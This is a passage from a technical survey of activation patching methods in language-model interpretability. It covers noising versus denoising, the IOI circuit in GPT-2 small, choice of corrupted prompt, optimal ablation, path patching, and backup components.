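| Greater-Than, starting year changed to 01 | GPT-2 XL | 0.10 |

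The two IOI rows for GPT-2 small give the most convincing comparison, because they differ only in the corrupted prompt. The very low values in the larger models are harder to interpret. A rank correlation over all heads weights the order of the many heads with almost no effect as heavily as the order of the few that matter, and larger models have more heads. Close prompts also explain why Vig and colleagues could assume no interaction in their study of gender bias. They had found nearly equal effects in both directions on prompts that differ by a single pronoun.

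INT also nearly disappears in some of the networks used to test circuit-finding methods. Tracr is a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer, so the true circuit is known in advance. It stores each program variable in its own part of the residual stream, and each operation reads only the variables it needs. A component and its bypass can therefore interact only if a later operation combines them, for example by comparing two counts. Vaidvanathan and colleagues checked all 129 Tracr programs in the InterpBench collection. In 99 of them, INT was below 0.00001 in magnitude for every component and every pair of inputs. In the other 30, it was still zero in nearly half of the cases where patching changed the output. Mixing up noising and denoising would not change the scores on most of these programs, so success on them is weak evidence that a method will work on a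 trained language model.

### What each ranking misses in the IOI circuit

When the corrupted prompt contains three unrelated names, the two directions highlight different halves of the IOI circuit. The table gives the range of effects within each group of heads.

| Group | Noising effect | Denoising effect | INT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token | +0.17 to +0.54 | −0.14 to 0.00 | +0.18 to +0.54 |
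| Previous-token | +0.06 to +0.45 | −0.01 to 0.00 | +0.07 to +0.45 |
| Induction | +0.11 to +1.08 | 0.00 to +0.02 | +0.11 to +1.06 |
| S-inhibition | +0.51 to +1.21 | −0.02 to +0.25 | +0.38 to +1.24 |
| Name mover | −0.47 to +0.38 | +0.82 to +2.58 | −2.28 to −0.44 |
| Negative name mover | −1.25 to −0.83 | −1.61 to −0.85 | +0.02 to +0.37 |
| Backup name mover | −0.36 to +0.34 | −0.36 to +0.48 | −0.37 to +0.18 |

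Denoising ranks the three name movers in the top three of 144 heads. Of the nine duplicate-token, previous-token and induction heads, which detect the repeated name, only L5H5 makes the top 26, in 19th place. L8H6, an S-inhibition head, has the largest noising effect of any head in the model but ranks 133rd under denoising.

The corrupted prompt explains much of this. Using an early head's clean value restores the signal that a name was repeated and where. But the names in the corrupted prompt are Anna, Paul and Kate, so the name movers cannot copy Mary or John, however the signal steers them. A name mover's clean value already carries "Mary" because it comes from a run in which all the earlier heads worked normally.

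Noising places all nine early heads in the top 26 but ranks the heads that write the answer too low. L9H9 drops from first to twelfth. Four backup heads that behave like name movers also drop: L10H10 from 4th to 20th, L10H6 from 5th to 15th, L10H1 from 6th to 21st, and L9H0 from 12th to 128th. Their negative INT means that they matter less when the rest of the network is clean, but joint ablations are needed to identify which other components compensate for them.

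Part of the problem with noising comes from ranking by signed effect. If we rank the same effects by absolute value, the name mover L9H6 rises from third-last to ninth.

These averages also combine prompt pairs with very different effects. For 22 of the circuit's 26 heads, the standard deviation of the denoising effect across prompt pairs is larger than the average.

Using the denoising effect alone, on the grounds that INT is contamination, would remove most of the early heads from the circuit. In epidemiology, Ikram and VanderWeele argue in *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction* (2015) that researchers often treat mediated interaction as a nuisance when it can be informative. Vaidvanathan and colleagues take the same view of neural networks. The IOI results support this view, since INT is fairly consistent within most of the groups that Wang and colleagues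 had identified by other means.

### AND, OR and what they leave out

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives an earlier explanation for the gap between the two directions. Noising reveals both components of an AND pair, but denoising reveals neither, because restoring one component in a corrupted run leaves the other corrupted. The results are reversed for an OR pair. The paper associates AND with components that work in sequence and OR with components that work in parallel, such as backup heads.

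Heimersheim and Nanda describe noising as a test of whether activations are necessary to maintain a behaviour, and denoising as a test of whether they are sufficient to restore it. They illustrate the difference with an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" onto the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination. The corrupted prompt consists of random words. Noising the head or the neuron breaks the completion. Denoising the neuron restores it, but denoising the head does not, because the word at the second position is still random. The head is still relevant, because the neuron's clean value already includes the head's effect.

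Much of the IOI circuit fits this account. The early heads and the S-inhibition heads work in sequence and have positive INT, while the name movers have negative INT and look like alternatives to one another. The negative name movers do not fit. Restoring L10H7 to a corrupted run lowers the logit difference by 1.61, but in a clean run the head lowers it by only 1.25. Because of this difference, its INT is +0.365, the same sign as an induction head's, even though L10H7 is not a necessary input to anything that helps the right answer.

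The two cases differ in their pairwise interaction with L8H6, which is negative for L5H5 and positive for L10H7. A positive INT can therefore mean either that a component needs the others in order to help or that the others limit its harm. We need at least the sign of the component's own effect to tell which.

Chen and colleagues turned the AND/OR account into a procedure for sorting connections. They search for two circuits, one by noising and one by denoising, and compare their edges, where an edge is a connection from one component to a later one:

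- edges that appear only in the noising circuit belong to AND gates;
- edges that appear only in the denoising circuit belong to OR gates;
- edges that appear in both belong to ADDER gates, whose inputs contribute separately.

To check the labels on IOI in GPT-2 small, they removed one or two edges into the same component and measured the change in the model's output probabilities. The results were consistent with the labels. For AND gates, removing two edges changed the probabilities about as much as removing one. For OR gates, removing one edge changed them little, and for ADDER gates, removing two changed them much more than removing one.

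Chen and colleagues also searched for a single circuit by adding the noising and denoising criteria together. Removing this combined circuit damaged the model more than removing a noising circuit with the same number of edges, which suggests that the noising circuit missed alternative routes. The combined circuits also varied less between random seeds. With one search method and 1,000 edges, two noising circuits for IOI differed by about 90 more edges on average than two combined circuits. However, when everything else was ablated, the combined circuit reproduced the model's behaviour only about as well as the noising circuit, and they acknowledge that the benefit is mostly theoretical for now.

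The labels depend on the cutoff the researcher uses to include edges in each circuit. If one of the two circuits is much larger than the other, edges whose effects simply add end up in only one circuit and get the wrong label. Chen and colleagues therefore give both circuits the same number of edges. When they compared a 100-edge noising circuit with denoising circuits of 60 to 140 edges, the labels were acceptable when the sizes were about equal. Matching sizes is a reasonable working rule, but it does not guarantee that both searches stop at the same strength of effect.

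In the resulting IOI circuit, AND gates usually combine heads with different roles, such as duplicate-token and previous-token heads feeding an induction head. OR gates almost always combine heads with the same role, such as several induction heads feeding one S-inhibition head. The OR-gate finding is hard to reconcile with L5H5's noising effect of 1.08, because corrupting one induction head should have little effect if they were fully interchangeable. The two results may be compatible, because one edge carries only part of a head's effect, and because Chen and colleagues used a different corrupted prompt, which changes only the repeated name and leaves Mary and John in place.

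### Choosing the corrupted prompt

In *how to think about activation patching*, Nanda describes a model as made up of many circuits, many of which are active on any given input. Patching can reveal only the circuits that respond to the difference between the two prompts. For example, Heimersheim and Nanda explain that patching between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of" locates components that distinguish the two politicians, but not those that detect that the answer should be a country.

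The table applies their list of IOI corruptions to the sentence about Mary and John, where the answer is Mary.

| Names in the prompt | What changed | What patching traces |
|---|---|---|
| Mary and John … John | Nothing (clean prompt) | – |
| Anna and Paul … Paul | The names, but not the pattern of repetition | Where the model represents the names |
| Mary and John … Mary | Which name comes up twice | The identity and the position of the right answer |
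| John and Mary … Mary | The two names, swapped everywhere | The identity of the right answer, but not its position |
| Mary and John … Kate | The repetition | Detection of a repeated name |
| Anna and Paul … Kate | The names and the repetition | All the relevant components |

They recommend small changes while exploring, because these narrow down what each component tracks. To confirm a proposed circuit, they recommend a wide range of prompts that varies everything the circuit is supposed to use.

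*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) also recommends replacing words with similar ones, after comparing this with adding random noise to the vectors that represent the words. Heimersheim and Nanda report that the noise method is very sensitive to the amount of noise, and that with slightly too little the model can still produce the right completion. Zhang and Nanda tested only denoising, in models of up to 6 billion parameters.

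For IOI, swapping the names makes the noising and denoising rankings nearly the same, with a correlation of 0.919. But all four induction heads then drop out of the top 26 in the noising ranking, including L5H5, which ranks second when the corrupted prompt has three unrelated names. This is probably because swapping the names everywhere leaves the repeated name in the same position, and the induction heads carry information about that position. The two directions can therefore agree even when the prompts miss part of the mechanism.

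A swap brings another risk when the output measure is the logit difference, because the model favours the wrong name on the corrupted prompt. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that any patch that merely damages the model will weaken this preference and so look like a partial recovery. Plotting the logits of the two names separately would reveal this.

Some applications leave little choice of prompt. *reward-lens* (2026) describes a library for studying reward models, which score responses by how much people would prefer them. The library takes the preferred response as the clean input and the rejected one as the corrupted input, and offers noising and denoising as separate modes. Two responses can differ in almost every word, so the bound on INT allows a large gap between the results of the two modes. The library also copies activations position by position up to the length of the shorter response,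 so a value from one word may replace the value of an unrelated word.

### Which replacement value answers which question

When no matched prompt exists, the replacement value needs another source. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, ask how well the model could have done on a task without a given component. They argue that a replacement can cause damage in two ways. Deletion, the only one relevant to their question, removes the information that the component carried about the prompt. Spoofing adds misleading information, which makes later layers treat the prompt as a different one or puts them in a state that never occurred in training.

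Their method, optimal ablation, replaces the component's output with whichever constant a does the least damage:

a* = the value of a that minimises the average of L(output with the component set to a, original output)

where L is a loss function and the average runs over the task's prompts. They find a* by gradient descent, usually starting from the component's average output. No replacement that is independent of the prompt can do less damage on average. A replacement drawn at random has an average loss equal to the average of the losses of the constants it might take, and an average cannot be lower than its smallest member.

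Li and Janson compared the methods on every attention head and MLP layer of GPT-2 small, using IOI. For the median component, the table's third column gives the damage from optimal ablation as a share of the damage from each method. The last column shows how closely each method's ranking of components agrees with the ranking from patching with a matched prompt.

| Replacement | Question it answers | Optimal damage as a share | Rank correlation with matched prompt |
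|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | What if the component added nothing to the stream? | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Mean over the task's prompts | What if it gave its average output on every prompt? | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Value from a random prompt of the task (resampling) | What if it responded to some other prompt? | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Mean over corrupted prompts | What if it gave its average output when the trigger is absent? | 31.7% | 0.833 |
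| Value from the matched corrupted prompt | What if it responded as though the trigger were absent from this prompt? | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal constant | How well can the model do without the component's information about the prompt? | 100% | 0.907 |

For the median component, setting the output to zero does about nine times as much damage as the best constant, so most of the measured importance has little to do with lost information. Zero has no special meaning to the later layers, and *reward-lens* identifies it as especially likely to produce activations the model doesn't normally have. Resampling does more damage than the mean because every inserted value carries information about a specific wrong prompt. A matched prompt comes close to the optimum because it shares most of its words with the clean one, but this overlap may also let useful information through.

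The constant in optimal ablation, like the averages that Wang and colleagues used, can supply whatever is true of all the task's prompts, so a component that only signals that a name comes next would look unimportant. Neither optimal ablation nor mean ablation gives INT, because INT requires a complete corrupted run to pair with the clean one, and both methods insert a value that need not occur on any real prompt.

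The best constant for A when B is intact may not be the best when B is also removed. Refitting both constants for the joint run gives the smallest damage that removing the pair can cause. But the single and joint runs then use different replacement values, so the joint effect minus the sum of the individual effects reflects the refitting as well as the interaction. Keeping the original constants avoids this but reintroduces some spoofing in the joint run.

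## Counting and isolating causal paths as depth grows

Whatever value replaces a component's output, the change reaches the final answer along many routes. Part of it goes directly through the residual stream, and part goes through later components that respond to it. A component's individual effect combines all these routes, so if two components lie on the same route, both of their effects include it. The number of routes grows very quickly with depth.

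### How many paths a network has

A residual network consists of blocks that add their output to their input, so that yᵢ = yᵢ₋₁ + fᵢ(yᵢ₋₁). Information can either enter a block or bypass it. Writing out three blocks in terms of the original input y₀ gives

y₃ = y₀ + f₁(y₀) + f₂(y₀ + f₁(y₀)) + f₃(y₀ + f₁(y₀) + f₂(y₀ + f₁(y₀))).

Here y₀ appears eight times, once for each way of entering or bypassing the three blocks. *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks* (Veit, Wilber and Belongie, 2016) uses this expansion to show that n blocks give 2ⁿ paths from input to output, so deleting one block removes half of them. In a network with 54 blocks, paths enter 27 blocks on average, and more than 95% of paths enter between 19 and 35.

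Veit and colleagues' deletion experiments on image classifiers are now mainly of historical interest. Removing almost any single block from the 54-block network hardly changed its accuracy, while removing any layer from an older design without bypasses reduced accuracy to chance. They concluded that the paths do not strongly depend on each other. The single deletions don't establish this, because blocks that compensate for each other's removal also have small individual effects. The expansion is also not a sum of eight separate contributions, because f₃ acts on a sum of three terms, and a nonlinear function of a sum does not generally split into one part per term.

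In each transformer layer, the attention heads form one stage and the MLP forms the next. A path through one layer of GPT-2 small goes through one of the 12 heads or bypasses them all (13 options), then goes through the MLP or bypasses it (2 options). This gives 26 paths per layer and 26¹² paths through all 12 layers.

| What we count in GPT-2 small | Number |
|---|---|
| Components (144 heads and 12 MLPs) | 156 |
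| Edges, including those from the input and to the output | 11,611 |
| Paths from input to output | 26¹² ≈ 9.5 × 10¹⁶ |
| Subsets of components | 2¹⁵⁶ ≈ 9.1 × 10⁴⁶ |

These counts ignore token positions and treat each head as having one input. But a head takes three inputs from the stream. The query and key inputs determine where it attends, and the value input determines what it copies. Counting these inputs separately raises the number of edges to 32,491 and the number of paths to 74¹², or about 2.7 × 10²².

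A path is a single route that visits at most one head per layer, while a subset of components to patch can include any number of heads from the same layer. Patching L9H9 alone changes what travels along every path through that head, which is about 7.3 × 10¹⁵ paths, or one in 13. Patching one MLP affects half of all paths. Each subset is one possible joint patching experiment, and the path count measures how much that experiment lumps together.

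### Double counting in a linear network

A small example shows how shared paths stop individual effects from adding up. Let x be 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, and let two components and the output measure be

- M1 = x
- M2 = x + M1
- Y = x + M1 + 2·M2

On the clean prompt M1 is 1, M2 is 2 and Y is 6. On the corrupted prompt all three are 0, so the total effect is 6. Each path contributes the product of the coefficients along it:

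| Path | Contribution |
|---|---|
| x → Y | 1 |
| x → M1 → Y | 1 |
| x → M2 → Y | 2 |
| x → M1 → M2 → Y | 2 |

Noising the components gives the following results.

| Patched | M1 | M2 | Y | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 2 | 6 | – |
| M1 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| M2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| M1 and M2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 5 |

The individual effects add up to 7, which is more than the joint effect and even the total effect. The interaction is 5 − 3 − 4 = −2. It comes entirely from the path through both components, which contributes 2 and which both individual effects include.

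Every part of this network is linear. Denoising M1 or M2 gives the same effect as noising it, so INT is zero for both. Individual effects therefore may not be additive even when noising and denoising give the same result.

The same reasoning applies to any linear network. The joint effect of a set is the sum of the contributions of all paths through at least one member. The interaction of a pair is the negative of the total contribution of the paths through both members, and the interaction of a triple is the total contribution of the paths through all three. Two heads in the same layer never lie on the same path, so they do not interact in a linear network.

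Real networks also have nonlinear effects, but the linear case can help explain some of the IOI results. In a linear network, the interaction of −0.503 between L5H5 and L8H6 would mean that about 0.50 of L5H5's effect travels through L8H6. A path through a harmful component can contribute a negative amount, which makes the interaction positive. That may be why L8H6 and the negative name mover L10H7 have a positive interaction.

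### Path-specific effects and the recanting witness

Without linearity there are no fixed coefficients to multiply, so the effect of a path needs another definition. Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005), in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*, consider the effect of one variable on another along chosen paths only, with a set of edges excluded. The excluded edges carry baseline values. For the two-component network, we can write the output as

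Y(x, M1(x′), M2(x″, M1(x‴)))

with a separate copy of the input for each of the four paths. Setting all four copies to 1 gives the clean run, and setting all four to 0 gives the corrupted run. The path-specific effect of x → M1 → M2 → Y is the change when only x‴ goes from 0 to 1. In the linear example Y = x + x′ + 2(x″ + x‴), so the effect is 2.

M1 occurs twice in this expression. Isolating the path through both components requires M1 to pass its clean value to M2 and its corrupted value to the output in the same run. This makes M1 a recanting witness, which is a variable that the input directly affects and from which both a chosen path and an excluded path continue. The term refers to a witness who gives one account and then takes it back.

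Recanting witnesses are a serious obstacle in research on people. According to *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018), Avin and colleagues proved that, when there are no hidden variables, data can determine a path-specific effect if and only if the chosen paths have no recanting witness. (The result assumes a structural model of how each variable depends on its causes.)

*Quantifying an Adherence Path-Specific Effect of Antiretroviral Therapy* (2014) gives an example from HIV treatment. A drug's toxicity can affect a patient's health directly, and also by changing whether the patient keeps taking the drug. Isolating the second route requires knowing how the same patient would fare if their adherence responded to the toxicity they would have under one drug, while everything else responded to the toxicity they would have under another. No patient has both toxicity values at once,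 so measuring toxicity does not solve the problem.

The problem affects only some of the paths. In the two-component network, *On the magnitude, sign and ranking of recanting-twin path-specific effects* (2026) switches the input from one value to the other along one path at a time. Only one intermediate step needs M1 under both input values. The data can therefore determine the effects of the direct path and the path through M2 alone, and the combined effect of the two paths through M1, but not how that combined effect divides between them.

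Even the path through M2 alone requires a strong assumption. *Proximal Mediation Analysis with Hidden Recanting Witnesses* (2026) defines its effect with M1 held at the untreated value throughout:

Y(0, M1(0), M2(1, M1(0))) − Y(0, M1(0), M2(0, M1(0))), averaged over patients.

Estimating it requires the usual assumption that there are no unmeasured common causes, and also the assumption that certain variables in different counterfactual worlds are independent. No experiment can check this independence, because each patient can be observed in only one of those worlds.

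In *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators*, the formulas for some path-specific effects in a model with interactions contain the covariance between M1(0) and M1(1), a person's mediator values without and with the exposure. A larger sample does not reveal this covariance if each person is observed under only one of the two conditions.

Running a neural network twice gives both values. This matters for transformers because, as Vaidyanathan and colleagues point out, the residual stream creates a recanting witness for every component, since the stream that feeds a component also bypasses it. But ordinary patching gives a component only one value, which everything downstream receives. To isolate a path, we need a procedure that can send different values to different recipients.

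### Path patching, step by step

Wang and colleagues introduced such a procedure, called path patching, to find out which heads in the IOI circuit influence which others. It measures the path from a sender to a receiver:

1. Run the network on the clean and the corrupted prompt and store every head's output.
2. Run it on the clean prompt with the sender at its corrupted value and every other head frozen at its clean value. Recompute the MLPs and the normalisation steps. Record what the receiver would have computed from this stream, without letting that value continue through the network.
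3. Run the clean prompt once more with the sender back at its clean value. Insert the recorded value at the receiver and let later components respond.
4. Record the fall in the logit difference.

In the linear example, with M1 as the sender and M2 as the receiver, step 2 gives M2 = 1 + 0 = 1. Step 3 gives Y = 1 + 1 + 2 = 4. Y falls from 6 to 4, and this drop of 2 is the contribution of the path through both components.

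Wang and colleagues measure the sender's direct influence on the output by taking the final state of the residual stream as the receiver. They recompute the MLPs in step 2, so this direct influence includes routes through MLPs and excludes only routes through other heads.

Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the method to any set of paths. They copy each part of the network that has several recipients, so that every recipient gets its own copy, and repeat this back to the input. The network becomes a tree with one copy of the input for each path. For a network with two blocks, f₀ followed by f₁, this gives

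G(x₀, x₁, x₂, x₃) = f₁(f₀(x₃) + x₂) + f₀(x₁) + x₀.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues test a hypothesis about which paths matter for a behaviour by feeding the original input to the copies on those paths and a counterfactual input to all the others, then comparing the output with the unaltered network's. If the hypothesised paths carry the behaviour, the output should barely change. The researchers show that the patched output is a deterministic version of Pearl's path-specific effect.

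The tree for GPT-2 small would contain 9.5 × 10¹⁶ copies of the input, but we don't need to build it. Copies of a component that receive the same inputs produce the same output, so we can compute that output once and reuse it. A simple hypothesis needs only a few versions of each component.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tried the method on induction, in which a model that has seen "Nathan" earlier in a text predicts "athan" after a new "N". They used a two-layer transformer with eight heads per layer and no MLPs. In the standard explanation, a head in the first layer marks each token with the one before it, and an induction head in the second layer uses the mark to find the token to copy. The researchers restricted the inputs of the two induction heads to the paths in this explanation and measured how much of the heads' effect on the prediction loss remained.

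| Inputs restricted to the standard paths | Share of the effect explained |
|---|---|
| Value | 64.1% |
| Query | 48.7% |
| Key | 53.3% |
| All three | 28.2% |

The standard explanation therefore accounts for just over a quarter of what these heads do on ordinary text. Adding paths that let the heads use several recent tokens, and that let one head copy words that tend to recur, raised the share to 73.5%.

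The three restrictions also fail to add up. Separately they lose 35.9%, 51.3% and 46.7% of the effect, or 133.9% in all, but together they lose 71.8%. Sets of paths can interact just as sets of components can. (The score averages absolute differences in loss, so the gap is not exactly an interaction as defined for signed effects.)

### What path patching leaves to the researcher

Path patching lets one component send different outputs along different paths, but it leaves much of the estimand unspecified. The researcher still has to decide how finely to divide the network. A graph of whole heads cannot distinguish a path into a head's query from a path into its value, and a graph of neurons has far more paths than a graph of heads.

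The measured effect also depends on the counterfactual input. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested GPT-2 small on prompts of the form "The organization estimates that 40-", which it usually continues with another number. Adding noise to the representation of the first number along all paths through head L5H6 lowered the probability of a numerical continuation from 88.1% to 82.5%. Substituting a different number left it at 88.0%. The head seems to help detect that there is a number but not which number it is, so it matters only in the noise experiment.

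When a hypothesis excludes several paths, they can all receive the same counterfactual input or each receive a different one. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues use the same input by default. They also recommend measuring the discrepancy on each prompt before averaging, because a hypothesis that makes some predictions better and others worse can look accurate if the measure is the difference between two average losses.

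A set of paths can also score highly without being complete. Suppose identical components determine the output by majority vote. Any set of paths that includes a majority of these components reproduces the output perfectly, whatever the others do. A high score shows that the chosen paths are sufficient, but other paths may have the same effect.

### Recomputing or freezing later components

Much of the disagreement about how important a component is comes down to whether later components may respond to the change. In the linear example, noising M1 costs 3 if M2 recomputes and 1 if M2 stays frozen at its clean value. The first figure is M1's individual effect, which some papers call its total effect. The second is M1's direct effect, carried only by its own path to the output. (The pure direct effect discussed earlier is something else. It belongs to the prompt, and covers everything that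 bypasses the component.)

Direct effects are easier to add, because in a linear network the direct effects of all the components sum to their joint effect, which here is 1 + 4 = 5. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) notes that calculating them for every component at once also takes little compute. But direct effects miss components that affect the output only through other components. A component at any position before the last has no direct effect on the next word, because the network computes that word's logits from the final position. In the IOI task, L5H5 acts at the second "John", so its entire effect of 1.08 is indirect.

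Ranking components by direct effect therefore finds those that write the answer but misses those that prepare it. Tests for backup components are also based on the difference between the frozen and recomputed results.

Khemais (2026), in *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation*, calculates this gap for a head and the MLP in the same layer. Let r be the stream that reaches the MLP, η the part of the head's output that the researcher removes, and g the MLP together with its normalisation step. If the MLP recomputes, its output changes by

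g(r − η) − g(r) = −Dg(r)·η − R

where Dg(r) is the matrix of first derivatives of g. If g is smooth enough, R is at most proportional to ‖η‖². If the MLP stays frozen, this change is missing from the result. The first term is proportional to η, so for small changes the gap shrinks only as fast as the change itself. In the linear example there is no R, and the first term is the whole gap.

For components in different layers, Khemais finds a sum of such same-layer terms plus a cross-layer remainder, but does not claim that the remainder is small. He also tested five instances of the IOI task in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a more recent model than GPT-2, and measured an interaction in three. All three involved layers outside the case his theorem covers. The work is a single-author preprint with very few test cases, so it provides little evidence of how large the remainder usually is.

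### Paths that cancel

A component can have large effects along two paths but a small individual effect if one path helps the right answer and the other harms it. Exact patching then measures the small net effect correctly but doesn't show the two large effects behind it. Attribution patching doesn't show them either, and its estimate of the net effect can also be badly wrong.

Attribution patching estimates the effect of a patch by multiplying the change in the component's output by the gradient, the rate at which the output measure responds to that component in the clean run. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a survey, says that two forward passes and one backward pass give estimates for every component, and describes an extension to edges. Estimating the effects of 11,611 edges is feasible, unlike measuring those of nearly 10¹⁷ paths, but each edge still combines all the paths that use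 it.

Suppose a component's direct effect is 1.00 and its indirect effect is −0.90, so its individual effect is 0.10. If the gradient estimate of the indirect effect is 10% too large in magnitude, the estimated individual effect becomes 1.00 − 0.99 = 0.01, a tenth of its true value. A search that keeps only high-scoring components will then discard this one.

Kramár and colleagues propose a correction called GradDrop. It sets the gradient through one layer to zero, which has the same effect as freezing that layer's output at its clean value, and re-estimates every component's effect. It repeats this for each layer and averages the absolute values of the estimates. If a component's indirect effect runs through one of those layers, freezing that layer breaks the cancellation. GradDrop requires one extra backward pass per layer.

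They tested this on neurons in the language model Pythia-12B, using a single pair of prompts about cities and countries. For the three neurons where GradDrop corrected the worst underestimates, they computed the ratio of the direct effect to the individual effect. A ratio well above 1 means that indirect effects cancel much of the direct effect. Two of the neurons had ratios of 5.35 and 12.2, compared with a median of 0.77 among neurons with a direct effect. The third had a ratio of 0, so cancellation between direct and indirect effects can't explain its underestimate, although two indirect paths might have cancelled each other.

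Cancellation is less severe over many prompts because which paths cancel depends heavily on the prompt pair. Kramár and colleagues found that averaging over a set of prompts reduced the benefit of GradDrop.

A GradDrop score comes from networks in which one layer cannot respond, so it does not estimate the individual effect. Kramár and colleagues use it to decide which components to patch exactly. If a component's paths cancel almost completely, the exact patch will again show almost no effect, and only patching the paths separately will show that the component is active.

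### Dividing an effect among several mediators

Path-specific effects avoid the double counting in the linear example, since their sum is 1 + 1 + 2 + 2 = 6. But in a nonlinear network, the effect of a path depends on the values passed along the other paths.

Two mediators in sequence give four paths. While we switch one path from corrupted to clean, each of the other three can be in either state, so every path has 2³ = 8 versions of its effect. *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators* therefore defines 32 path-specific effects. Choosing one version for each path gives 8⁴ = 4,096 possible sums, but only 24 of them equal the total effect for every model.

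Each of the 24 valid sums corresponds to one of the 4! orders in which we can switch the four paths. We start from the corrupted run, switch one path at a time, and record the change at each step. The changes add up to the total effect because the sequence ends at the clean run. With n mediators in sequence, there are 2ⁿ paths and (2ⁿ)! orders, so three mediators give 40,320 orders.

All these orders give the same result in the linear example, but they can differ when the output is a product. Suppose Y = M1·M2, with M1 = x and M2 = x + M1 as before. Then Y = x′(x″ + x‴) and the total effect is 2. The path x → M1 → Y contributes 0 if we switch it first, because M2 is still 0. It contributes 1 if we switch it second and 2 if we switch it last. Restoring any one path alone in a corrupted run has no effect, although restoring all three together gives the full effect of 2.

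One solution is to average each path's effect over all the orders. For four paths, this gives a weight of 1/4 to the version with all other paths corrupted, 1/4 to the version with all of them clean, and 1/12 to each of the six mixed versions. These averages are the Shapley values from game theory, and they add up to the total effect. But they don't describe any single experiment, and *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators* advises also reporting how much the versions vary.

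Another option is to divide the effect more coarsely and assign each shared path to one mediator. In the linear example there are two ways to do this:

| Rule for the shared path | Neither mediator | M1 | M2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count it under M1 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| Count it under M2 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 6 |

The first row lists M1's full individual effect and M2's conditional effect once M1 is patched. The second row reverses the roles. Both are correct, so a statement that M1 accounts for half or a sixth of the effect needs to specify the rule used. This division has only n + 1 parts for n mediators.

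The simplest approach is to treat all the mediators as one block. Studies with several mediators often do this, according to Lin and VanderWeele (2017) in *Interventional Approach for Path-Specific Effects*. The effect through the block is the joint effect, which is 5 in the linear example. This approach requires no decision about shared paths, but it doesn't show how much each mediator contributes.

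*Interventional effects for mediation analysis with multiple mediators* (Vansteelandt and Daniel, 2017) takes a different approach, designed for data on people. The usual assumptions fail when the exposure affects something that influences both a mediator and the outcome, which happens whenever an earlier mediator affects a later one. Interventional effects replace the value a particular person's mediator would have taken with a random draw from the values found among comparable people, with or without the exposure. *Non-linear Mediation Analysis with High-dimensional Mediators whose Causal Structure is Unknown* (2020) explains that data can determine these effects under much weaker conditions.

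*Heterogeneous Mediation Analysis for Cox Proportional Hazards Model With Multiple Mediators* defines two ways to draw values for several mediators, either separately, each from its own distribution, or all together from their joint distribution. Only joint draws preserve the tendency of certain values to occur together.

This lets researchers treat the dependence between mediators as a separate contribution. *Mediation Analyses of the Mechanisms by Which Socioeconomic Status, Comorbidity, Stroke Severity* examines why stroke patients of low socioeconomic status more often die or need help with daily activities after three months. It estimates what would change if four mediators, including other illnesses and care in a stroke unit, had the same distribution as in better-off groups, both for all four together and for each separately. It also estimates the effect of equalising only how the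 mediators depend on one another.

Researchers who study networks don't need random draws to get around missing counterfactuals, but when they replace several components with values from random prompts, they face the same choice between joint and separate draws. Suppose two heads always output the same sign, +1 or −1 equally often, and the output measure is their product, which is always 1. Replacing one head's value with its value from a random prompt lowers the average product to 0, so each individual effect is 1. If both replacement values come from the same random prompt, the product stays at 1, so the joint effect is 0 and the interaction is −2. If they come from two separately drawn prompts, the average product falls to 0, so the joint effect is 1 and the interaction is −1.

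## Checking whether other components take over

If a component has a small individual effect, the network can do without it as long as everything else is free to respond. The component may still contribute to the output. For example, the name mover L9H9 writes the answer to the IOI task into the output, but patching it lowers the logit difference by only 0.29. To find out what makes up for a missing component, the researcher needs a further experiment that either removes the component and then tests the others, or prevents the others from responding.

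### Two rock throwers

*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) applies to neural networks a standard example of this problem from the philosophy of causation. Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle, and either rock would be enough to break it. If the rocks hit at the same time, the breaking is overdetermined, meaning it has more than one sufficient cause. If Suzy's rock arrives first, her throw preempts Billy's by breaking the bottle before his rock can. In both cases the bottle would have broken without Suzy's throw, so a test that removes only her throw shows no effect.

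Removing each throw alone, then both together, gives the OR pattern in both cases. To tell the cases apart, we have to remove Suzy's throw while making Billy's rock do exactly what it did originally.

| | Without Suzy's throw | Without Billy's throw | Without either | Without Suzy's throw, Billy's rock held to its original path and result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rocks hit together | Breaks | Breaks | Survives | Breaks |
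| Suzy's rock hits first | Breaks | Breaks | Survives | Survives |

The bottle stays whole in the second row because Billy's rock is held to its original result, which was to hit nothing. Researchers who study actual causation, meaning what caused a particular event, call variables held fixed in this way "witnesses". In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) credit the idea to Halpern's 2016 book on the subject and adapt it to language models.

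In a network, overdetermination could arise when either of two neurons alone can bring a third almost to its maximum, so removing one makes little difference. Mueller's example is a pair of neurons that detect geographical and political terms and both feed a component that predicts country names. The two could look interchangeable on a narrow set of prompts, but prompts from other domains might show how they differ. Preemption corresponds to a backup component that contributes little until the primary one fails.

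Mueller says that ablating single components would find the preempting component and miss only its preempted backup. That is true if the backup compensates only partly, because removing the preempting component then still does some damage. If the backup compensates fully, both individual effects are zero, as they are for the two throwers.

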